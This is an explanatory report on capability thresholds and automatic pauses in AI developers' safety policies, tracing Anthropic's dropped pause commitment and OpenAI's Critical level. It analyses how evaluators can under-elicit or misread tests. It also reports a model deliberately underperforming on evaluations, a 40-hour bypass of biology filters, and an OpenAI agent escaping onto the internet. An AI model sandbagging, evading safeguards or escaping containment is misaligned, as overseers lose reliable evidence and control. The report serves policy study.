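# Evaluation thresholds that trigger automatic pauses, and how they affect the evaluators

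## How a trigger puts pressure on the person who measures

Some companies that build advanced AI models have published safety policies in which they name dangerous abilities that a future model might have. They promise to test for each ability, and to stop releasing or developing the model if the tests find it before suitable safeguards are ready. The first such policies appeared in late 2023. By September 2024, when Holden Karnofsky described them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one, and sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones.

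Under a policy like this, work continues unless the evaluators find that the model has the ability that triggers a pause, in which case a product may be delayed for months. The evaluators know this before they start, and it may affect which tests they choose, how hard they push the model and what they record. The evidence of such effects from AI developers and their testers is mostly documents and testimony, with very few measurements. The studies that establish cause and effect come from other fields, including pollution auditing and school examinations.

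### Threshold, trigger and pause

Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, calls the basic unit an *if-then commitment*. If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's worked example, the model can advise a malicious amateur so well that the amateur has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. In the notes' rough figures, the amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would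 be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

The amateur's 10% chance is a *threshold*, a score or a description of a capability that someone fixes in advance and later compares with an evaluation result. A *trigger* is a rule that sets a consequence for crossing the threshold. If the rule requires deployment or development to stop until stated conditions are met, without anyone deciding again whether to stop, the trigger sets off an *automatic pause*.

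Many triggers are looser than that. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment or development on hold or bring in other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. With wording like this, crossing a threshold can lead to more measurement and no pause. Anthropic committed to pausing in its early policy but has since dropped that commitment.

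The *evaluator* is whoever runs the tests or interprets the results. Developers have their own evaluation teams. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) also found a handful of specialised outside organisations, mostly non-profits, and a growing set of government AI safety institutes. All the testing was voluntary at the time. A developer's own team feels the pressure most directly because its employer both funds the tests and bears the cost of a pause.

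### From the threat to the stop

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) divide the testing of an existing model into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take some action if it can. Barnett and Thiergart focus on what evaluators must assume at each step for the result to mean anything. Each assumption also involves a choice by the evaluator, who has more choices to make when scoring and interpreting the results.

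The evaluator first chooses which threats to include in the threat model, the account of who could do what harm with the system. A threat left out will never produce a threshold crossing. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might one day be able to justify claiming that their list of threats from human misuse is complete, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They are much less hopeful about systems that act on their own, which may find routes to harm that no human has thought of.

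Evaluators cannot run the real experiment, in which amateurs try to build and release a weapon with the model's help, so they choose a substitute. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists several, ranging from laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, to sets of questions about chemistry and biology, the most common kind in 2024. A substitute supports a claim of safety only if a model that fails it could not succeed at the dangerous task. Easy questions meet this condition fairly well, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but evaluators cannot tell from a good score how close a model is.

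For that reason, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model could guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are expensive and slow, which gives an evaluator who would prefer not to know the result a respectable reason to skip them.

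*Elicitation* is the effort (prompts, tools, fine-tuning, time) that evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability, and they decide when they have done enough. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes a 2024 case that suggests how much this decision can change a result. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error, in a security benchmark named CyberSecEval 2. When a second team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. If there had been a threshold at 50%, the first team would have truthfully reported that the model was far below it, and the second that it was far above.

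Evaluators also have to make decisions about scoring, such as how many attempts the model gets and whether a partial answer counts. A high score may come from brittle memorisation of similar problems in the training data, so an evaluator sometimes has good reason to discount it, but can just as easily discount it for a poor reason.

Someone then has to compare the score with the threshold, which is often a verbal description. Karnofsky notes that phrases in the early company policies, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", leave a lot of room for interpretation. This mattered little while models failed the easy tests, because they were far from the threshold on nearly any reading, but it matters more as models improve. Some developers also build in a buffer by setting the trigger at tasks easier than the one they fear. This is sensible caution, but it means that crossing the threshold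 does not show that the danger has arrived, and people who dislike the result can correctly point this out.

The evaluator then declares "crossed", "not crossed", or "we cannot tell". Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests set only a lower bound on ability. A model that fails a task may have needed a better prompt, and evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have drawn out everything it can do. A *rule-out*, a finding that a model lacks a capability, is therefore a stronger claim than a finding that tests did not show the capability, and the Carnegie Endowment primer expresses doubt that anyone will ever manage a complete one. Any declaration of "not crossed" goes beyond the evidence, and the evaluator decides how far beyond it is acceptable to go.

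An automatic pause takes effect without any further decision, which is both the appeal of the design and the source of its problems. When executives make the final decision, they can accept an unwelcome finding and continue anyway, so the finding itself does little to constrain them. When the pause is automatic, anyone who wants to avoid it has to avoid the finding, so the pressure that would have fallen on the final decision falls instead on the people who choose, run and interpret the tests.

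### What it costs to say "crossed"

A toy model, invented for this report along with its numbers, helps show how strong this pressure can be. Let $D$ be what the evaluator's side loses by declaring a threshold crossed, such as a delayed product, a lost client or a damaged career. Let $q$ be the chance that a wrong "not crossed" finding is discovered, and $F$ the penalty if it is. The evaluator believes with probability $p$ that the AI model has crossed the threshold.

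Declaring a crossing costs $D$ for certain. Saying "not crossed" costs nothing if that is true, and costs $F$ if it is false and someone finds out, which gives an expected cost of $p \cdot q \cdot F$. An evaluator who cares only about these costs declares a crossing when $D < pqF$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{D}{qF}.$$

| Cost of declaring, $D$ | Chance of discovery, $q$ | Penalty, $F$ | Confidence needed to declare |
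|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 50% |
| 18 | 0.5 | 40 | 90% |
| 22 | 0.5 | 40 | never declares |
| 18 | 0.9 | 40 | 50% |

When $D$ is 10, the evaluator declares a crossing if it is more likely than not. At 18 the evaluator must be nearly certain, and at 22 no evidence is enough, because the largest expected loss from staying silent (20) is smaller than the loss from declaring. In the last row, the threshold returns to 50% even though $D$ is still high, only because a false report is more likely to be discovered.

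The sizes of these quantities for AI are largely guesswork. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes voluntary policies with little outside oversight or enforcement, and Bova and colleagues remark that developers faced no explicit consequences for going back on them. That suggests $F$ is small. As for $q$, a mistaken "not crossed" surfaces mainly when someone else later draws the capability out of the model or does harm with it. $D$ depends on how ready the developer is. If the safeguards already exist, a crossing delays nothing and the developer loses almost nothing by declaring it, so the pressure is worst for the unprepared developer, whose model most needs stopping. $D$ would also fall if competitors had to pause at the same time.

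The obvious objection to the model is that most evaluators care about more than the consequences for themselves. Many took the job because they worry about these dangers. If we add a loss $H$ that the evaluator bears whenever a "not crossed" is wrong, even if nobody discovers the error, the required confidence becomes $D/(qF + H)$. With $D = 22$, $qF = 20$ and $H = 20$, an evaluator who would otherwise never have declared does so at 55% confidence. Conscience can thus lower the required confidence as enforcement does, though a developer under commercial pressure has some say in whom it hires and could choose less conscientious evaluators.

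Evaluators can also be biased towards declaring a crossing. A research group may depend on striking findings for its grants, or a firm may sell the safeguards that a crossing would make compulsory. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the evaluator gains $G$ by declaring a crossing, and incurs a penalty $L$ if the declaration is false and someone exposes it, which happens with chance $s$, it declares when $G > (1-p)sL$, or when $p > 1 - G/(sL)$. With $s = 0.5$ and $L = 40$, it declares when $p$ is above 50% if the gain is 10, above 10% if the gain is 18, and at any probability if the gain is 22. A false "crossed" may also be less likely to be exposed than a false "not crossed". One good demonstration can refute a false "not crossed", but refuting a false "crossed" requires showing that an ability is absent, which tests do badly. Fresh problems that the model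 cannot have memorised will catch some false alarms, but they don't help against an evaluator who says only that a crossing "cannot be ruled out".

### Distortion without a lie

Evaluators can affect whether a reported score crosses the threshold without inventing a number. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a threshold of 50%, and a model answers each question correctly with probability 55%, independently of the others. The model's true accuracy is above the threshold, but by chance it will score below 50 about 13% of the time. If the evaluators run the test three times, independently, and report the lowest score, the chance of a result below the threshold rises to about 35%. If they report the average of the same three runs, the chance is about 4%, and if they report the highest score, it is about 0.25%.

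An evaluator can arrive at the 35% without ever deciding to pick the lowest score. Suppose the first run scores 56. Someone reasonably wonders whether the grading was too lenient, or whether a few of the questions had leaked onto the web, so the team runs the test again. If the first run had scored 47, nobody would have looked for a fault. A team that reruns the test up to twice in this way, and stops as soon as the score drops below the threshold, ends up below it just as often as a team that reports the lowest of three scores, even though it has a sincere reason for every rerun.

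Sampling noise matters only when the model is close to the threshold. The design of the test battery can do damage at a greater distance, and Bova and colleagues have a formal account of how. They place danger on a single scale and write $y_t$ for the model's true level. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests above the true level always fail, so the estimate can fall short of the truth but can never exceed it. A function $r(y)$ describes how sensitive the tests are at each level of danger. The chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold $y^*$ is then

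$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the probability of detection is $1 - e^{-k(y_t - y^*)}$. A model exactly at the threshold has no chance of being detected, and the chance reaches 50% only when the model is about $0.69/k$ past it. Halving the sensitivity doubles that distance. A reluctant team can therefore report every result faithfully and still detect the crossing late because it built few hard tests. The paper attributes gaps in testing to uncertainty about AI progress and to competition between laboratories, and it recommends splitting effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe abilities. Its model of detection is theoretical and includes no data on how real evaluators behave.

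The tested model, too, may respond to a trigger that it knows about, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development would have to halt if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. In the toy model, a poorly supported "not crossed" would then have the same consequence as a crossing, so an evaluator would gain nothing by testing lightly. The remedy is clever but severe. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt development almost immediately. The rule would also put pressure on the outside experts, because their verdict could now halt development.

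### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two social scientists noticed the general problem in the 1970s. One was Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, and he stated it as two "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of Chicago, where people distrusted the vote totals but trusted the census, even though the city took elaborate precautions against fraud in its voting and few in its census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

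Campbell also described police departments that came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some officers left complaints unrecorded, or put off recording them until they had solved the case. The police were in a similar position to a developer's own evaluation team, because they produced the figure by which others judged them. Campbell took such evidence seriously, though he conceded that most of it was anecdotal.

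Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to a paper that Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The usual wording, repeated in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) remembers it as a "jocular footnote" and gives a slightly different wording, in which a government relies on the regularity. He was joking about a problem that had affected his own work. He had helped to estimate a stable relation between the amount of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank had used the work as one argument for lifting controls on credit. The relation broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations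 failed in most developed countries at the time, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had picked as its guide.

The two laws describe different failures. Goodhart's concerns the link between an indicator and what it stands for, such as the link between a score on biology questions and a real ability to help an amateur build a weapon. That link can weaken even when every reported score is accurate. Campbell's first law concerns the people who produce the indicator, so it fits the evaluator's position better. Goodhart later came close to Campbell's point in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short entry on a central banking blog. He writes that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may look away when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome.

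Neither man estimated how large the distortion is, and Goodhart says he based his remark on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, have since formally modelled a prediction rule whose future subjects can manipulate its inputs at a known cost. They choose the rule that would predict best after people had adjusted to it.

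## Anthropic's pause commitment and why it was dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had such a policy. For more than two years, the text implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said one of several reasons was that the prospect of a pause had been putting pressure on the company's own risk assessments.

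### Safety levels and an implied pause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place. ASL-3 had a deployment standard, meant mainly to keep people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would apply to.

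By the spring of 2025 the policy had three higher thresholds. A model would reach CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5 meant a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one year.

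If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing dangers from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The safeguards for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 remained vague, but they were generally understood to include protecting the model's weights from state-backed hackers.

Anthropic described all this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) read this as an implied promise to pause. They also pointed to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe by reckless scaling. In 2024 Anthropic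 widened it into a *competitor clause*, which let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate. The pause was therefore not fully automatic, because a rival's behaviour could cancel it.

The changes most relevant to the pause come from the log that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page and from Williams and Freund.

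| Version | Date | Main changes affecting the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, implied pause, narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; competitor clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
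| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No implied pause; Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's trust over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year alongside version 2.0 and admitted several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests so that its teams would not have to rush elicitation. Leaving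 out the elicitation techniques would have made a model look weaker than it was, a result that would suit an evaluator reluctant to trigger a pause. But nothing in the review suggests that anyone skipped them for that reason, and Anthropic volunteered the information.

### The activation of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It did not announce that a model had crossed the threshold for weapons assistance. This is a *precautionary activation*, in which a developer applies the safeguards tied to a threshold because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI has classified models on a similar basis.

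The policy worked here roughly as its designers had hoped. Because Anthropic had the safeguards ready, doubt about the model meant it had to run them but did not have to pause. The company later judged the burden of running them reasonable.

However, whether the safeguards were ready was a matter of judgement, and on 14 May, shortly before the activation, Anthropic had changed the standard they had to meet. The ASL-3 security standard had required Anthropic to show that its weights were safe from all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2, which the company called a minor revision, also excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

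There is a reasonable case for the change. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and some thought it required stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, and thinks the company probably met the lower bar even without some of its new security measures. But if the standard had kept its wider scope, Anthropic might have had to delay the release or admit that it fell short. A developer can avoid a pause by finding either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards are good enough, and a footnote that redefines "good enough" makes the second finding easier. The record doesn't show which consideration led Anthropic to make the change.

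### Ruling out a capability when the tests are too easy

The activation left Anthropic in what Karnofsky calls the *grey zone*, where evidence supports neither "the risk is low" nor "the risk is high". By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick and easy biology tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model was safe, but passing the tests did not show that it was dangerous either.

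Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, and trials like this take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the studies finish. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This undermined the original plan. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The threshold therefore had to come early enough to prevent serious danger, but late enough for the danger to be obvious to outsiders. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to meet both conditions.

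Anthropic had similar trouble with its AI research threshold, AI R&D-4. On 10 February 2026 it stated that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Noam Brown, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out a crossing as inadequate. Anthropic had conceded much of this point.

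Anthropic tried to limit how much depended on its own subjective judgment. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with the finding. As a precaution, it in effect did some of the work that AI R&D-4 requires. That is a sensible response to an uncertain test, and a report takes little enough work that a company can do it honestly, which would be harder with a pause of a year or more.

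Fourteen days later, Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold in version 3.0. The only AI research threshold left was the old definition of AI R&D-5, and Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case at either level. This can be seen as retiring a test that had stopped being informative, but the company also dropped the threshold just as it was finding it difficult to say that its model was below it.

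### Karnofsky's account

On the day of the change, Karnofsky (2026) published his own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked on the original idea with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main responsibility, and began pushing for the revision the next month. He writes that he takes "significant responsibility" for the revision and favours nearly all of it.

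He had hoped that such policies would push companies to build safeguards quickly, to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public standard. He also hoped they would give regulators tested practices to copy and lead people to agree more about the dangers. A long voluntary pause was never a core goal for him. He thinks it is bad for a responsible developer to slow down while others carry on.

Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate models that scan conversations for weapons-related content and block it. Other teams also had to run the classifiers cheaply inside the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners who sell access to the models to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes that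 Anthropic would not have done all this without something like the policy. He calls it a *partial* success because he is unsure that it was worth the effort.

He is more ambivalent about security. The policy led Anthropic to spend heavily on protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He suspects that duller security work, useful against many kinds of attack, may have suffered.

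Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a target helps when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak target was both, but the targets for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were nowhere near achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so tightly that the effect would be similar. A RAND report on model security, which both he and Anthropic cite, describes its highest standard as "currently not possible". So Anthropic's staff could gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

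According to Karnofsky, everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could be extremely damaging to the company. He also thought it would do the public little good, since a company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm and its rivals would move ahead. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a reader took his remark as a sign of failed governance, he replied that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives.

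I think Karnofsky's account deserves some weight as evidence that the pressure existed, because he was there, he describes the mechanism precisely, and the account is awkward to publish about his own employer.

Karnofsky's account is weaker evidence about whether the pressure changed any finding. He names no test that the company dropped and no result that it read too generously. He says every call was reasonable, but he took part in the process, and he was arguing for a change that he had led. One commenter complained that nobody had mentioned that Karnofsky stood to become extremely rich through his marriage when Anthropic sold shares to the public. None of this makes his account false, but a person in his position would find it easy to believe that a costly rule was also harmful.

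The contrast between ASL-3 and ASL-4 gives him some support. Both levels carried the same implied pause. The ASL-3 safeguards were within reach, and Anthropic accepted the consequences of a crossing it could not confirm. At ASL-4, where the safeguards were out of reach, its staff felt pressure to find that no crossing had occurred. The toy model predicts this pattern when declaring a crossing becomes more burdensome. But two cases at one company cannot establish it, and Anthropic never had to declare an ASL-4 crossing while the old rule was in force.

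Karnofsky also thinks the policy got its force mostly from everyone at Anthropic knowing that a goal was public and had the leaders' support, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance. He doubts that the threat to stop training added much. If he is right, the pause commitment put a lot of pressure on the evaluators and produced little extra safety work.

### What Anthropic put in its place

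Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 protections, but protection against state-level theft of model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. The report describes the models' capabilities, the ways they could do harm and the safeguards in use, and assesses the overall risk. Karnofsky expects such reports to be more honest than findings under the old policy because no conclusion triggers a drastic penalty. He writes that under the old policy the company would constantly have had to argue that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were adequate.

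The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public, non-binding goals. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

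That was a substantial goal with a measurable result. Another goal was to launch some "moonshot" security projects. Anthropic had launched them by 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 came out, and counted the goal as achieved. Because the company chooses its own goals and grades itself on them, the pressure that used to affect its threshold findings can now affect which goals it chooses. Missing a goal would hurt the company far less than a pause, so it should be less tempted to choose easy goals or grade itself generously.

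The standard for going ahead has changed too. The introduction to Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, 8 July) includes the aim of ensuring that the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs. A high-risk model could pass that test if its expected benefits were higher. One reader of version 3.0 noticed that a Risk Report must weigh risks against benefits, but nothing obliges the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision, to follow the result.

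### The objections

Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to support it on balance. They compare three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the commitment and pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little to the danger rivals were already causing, even if they actually added a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly.

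Their point about the escape clause applies to competitor clauses generally. Such a clause shifts some of the pressure from deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold to judging how much risk the company's model adds, which is harder to answer and easier to fudge. The problem remains in Version 3.0, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly by arguing that the added risk is small. However, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, must approve any report that relies on this argument.

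Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, whereas a report that admits to high risk and defends the release will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), cites the loss of the commitment as one reason he doubts what kind of company Anthropic is.

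Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected more strongly. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, so he regards the change as a broken promise. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for people thinking otherwise. Habryka replies that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. He exempts Karnofsky from this criticism because he has found him consistent over the years.

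Habryka also disputes the success story. He believed that a serious attacker could get past any model's safeguards with about ten hours of work. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example reported that a later method for getting past the biology filters had taken about 40 hours, after which Anthropic fixed the flaw. The safeguards were evidently worth something, though 40 hours is not long for someone set on building a weapon.

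He concludes more broadly that the whole approach has failed: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He means that nobody has produced clear capability tests and that no company or country has stuck to the consequences. He would rather have spent the effort on laws that slow AI development directly. Karnofsky replied that he saw even less political appetite for such laws.

A different commenter defended the pause by comparing it with nuclear deterrence. On this view, a commitment is meant to influence rivals beforehand, and it works only if they believe you will carry it out even when doing so has become a bad idea. Whether a pause would help once the race is under way is therefore, the commenter argues, the wrong question. This is a good argument against judging the pause only by what would happen once it began. But the commitment can work only if rivals would rather slow down together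 than win, and Karnofsky is convinced that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Anthropic's commitment was never fully credible, so it didn't show whether a credible one would have worked.

### Keeping the pause and moving the judgement

If the prospect of a pause distorts a company's judgement, one remedy is to drop the pause and another is to have someone outside the company make the judgement. Another of Karnofsky's critics argued that the admission of such pressure calls into question whether Anthropic can govern itself at all, and that the company responded by binding itself even less.

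An outside evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid would not be hurt by a product delay. But Karnofsky sees practical obstacles to outside review. Anthropic would be giving outsiders highly sensitive information and the authority to comment on it publicly, with little recourse if their comments were unreasonable. Truly independent reviewers are hard to find because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. He also doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on one company's practices. When he wrote, Anthropic had tried outside review only in a partial pilot covering one of its four threat models. These obstacles are good reasons to expect imperfect reviewers, but weaker reasons to leave the decision with the people under the most pressure.

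The grey zone is a bigger difficulty, because an impartial judge can make the reading of the evidence more trustworthy but cannot supply missing evidence. An honest outsider who looked at the biology evidence in 2025 would also have had to say "we cannot tell". Whether the developer must then pause depends on the burden of proof. If it must pause unless someone can rule the capability out, development stops, perhaps for years. If it must pause only when someone demonstrates the capability, it can continue.

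Because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic could also have rewritten it after an unfavorable evaluation. Only a law or some other outside obligation could prevent that. One commenter pointed to the European Union's Code of Practice, under which companies agree to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. That condition comes from outside the company, but the company still decides whether it is met.

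So the remedy would have addressed the problem Karnofsky reports, but not the problem of safeguards that were out of reach. Anthropic could have combined it with a milder consequence. Version 3.0 was only a small step in that direction, requiring outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic also agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

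### A crossing declared in November 2026

Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic reported that it had crossed its AI research threshold, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article, which an AI system wrote for a Swedish news site under a human editor, is a second-hand account based on the *Financial Times* and CASRAI, a research administration organisation. According to CASRAI, by 10 November Anthropic had changed its share sale filing from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it. The *Financial Times* reported on the eve of the sale that the company had activated part of its policy.

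The threshold is essentially the old AI R&D-5, one of the two that Karnofsky had said would be so damaging to cross. Under version 3.0, crossing it commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. These milder consequences may well be part of the reason the company could admit to crossing it.

Too much else had changed for the episode to serve as a test. The models were more capable. That same month, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). An outside body was therefore now producing evidence on the same question. In April, Anthropic had also clarified that the definition meant twice the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers.

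The statement also appeared in a document for investors, and a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute and a fierce critic of Anthropic, claims that the company privately tells potential investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. If so, Anthropic had something to gain from declaring that the threshold had been crossed, and the declaration doesn't prove that its evaluators' judgement had become freer. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 without being certain that it was required, while the implied pause was still in force.

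At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He said no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's leaders chose to delay without an evaluator having to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

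## OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and the stops of 2026

When Anthropic dropped its implied pause, OpenAI's safety policy still contained an explicit one. OpenAI sorts dangerous models into two levels, High and Critical, and its policy requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has decided what protections such a model needs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model named Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released Astra two days later. By the end of the month it had stopped training its most capable models because one of its agents had got onto the internet, an event that no threshold in the policy covered.

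### What each level requires

The policy dates from December 2023. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
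| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
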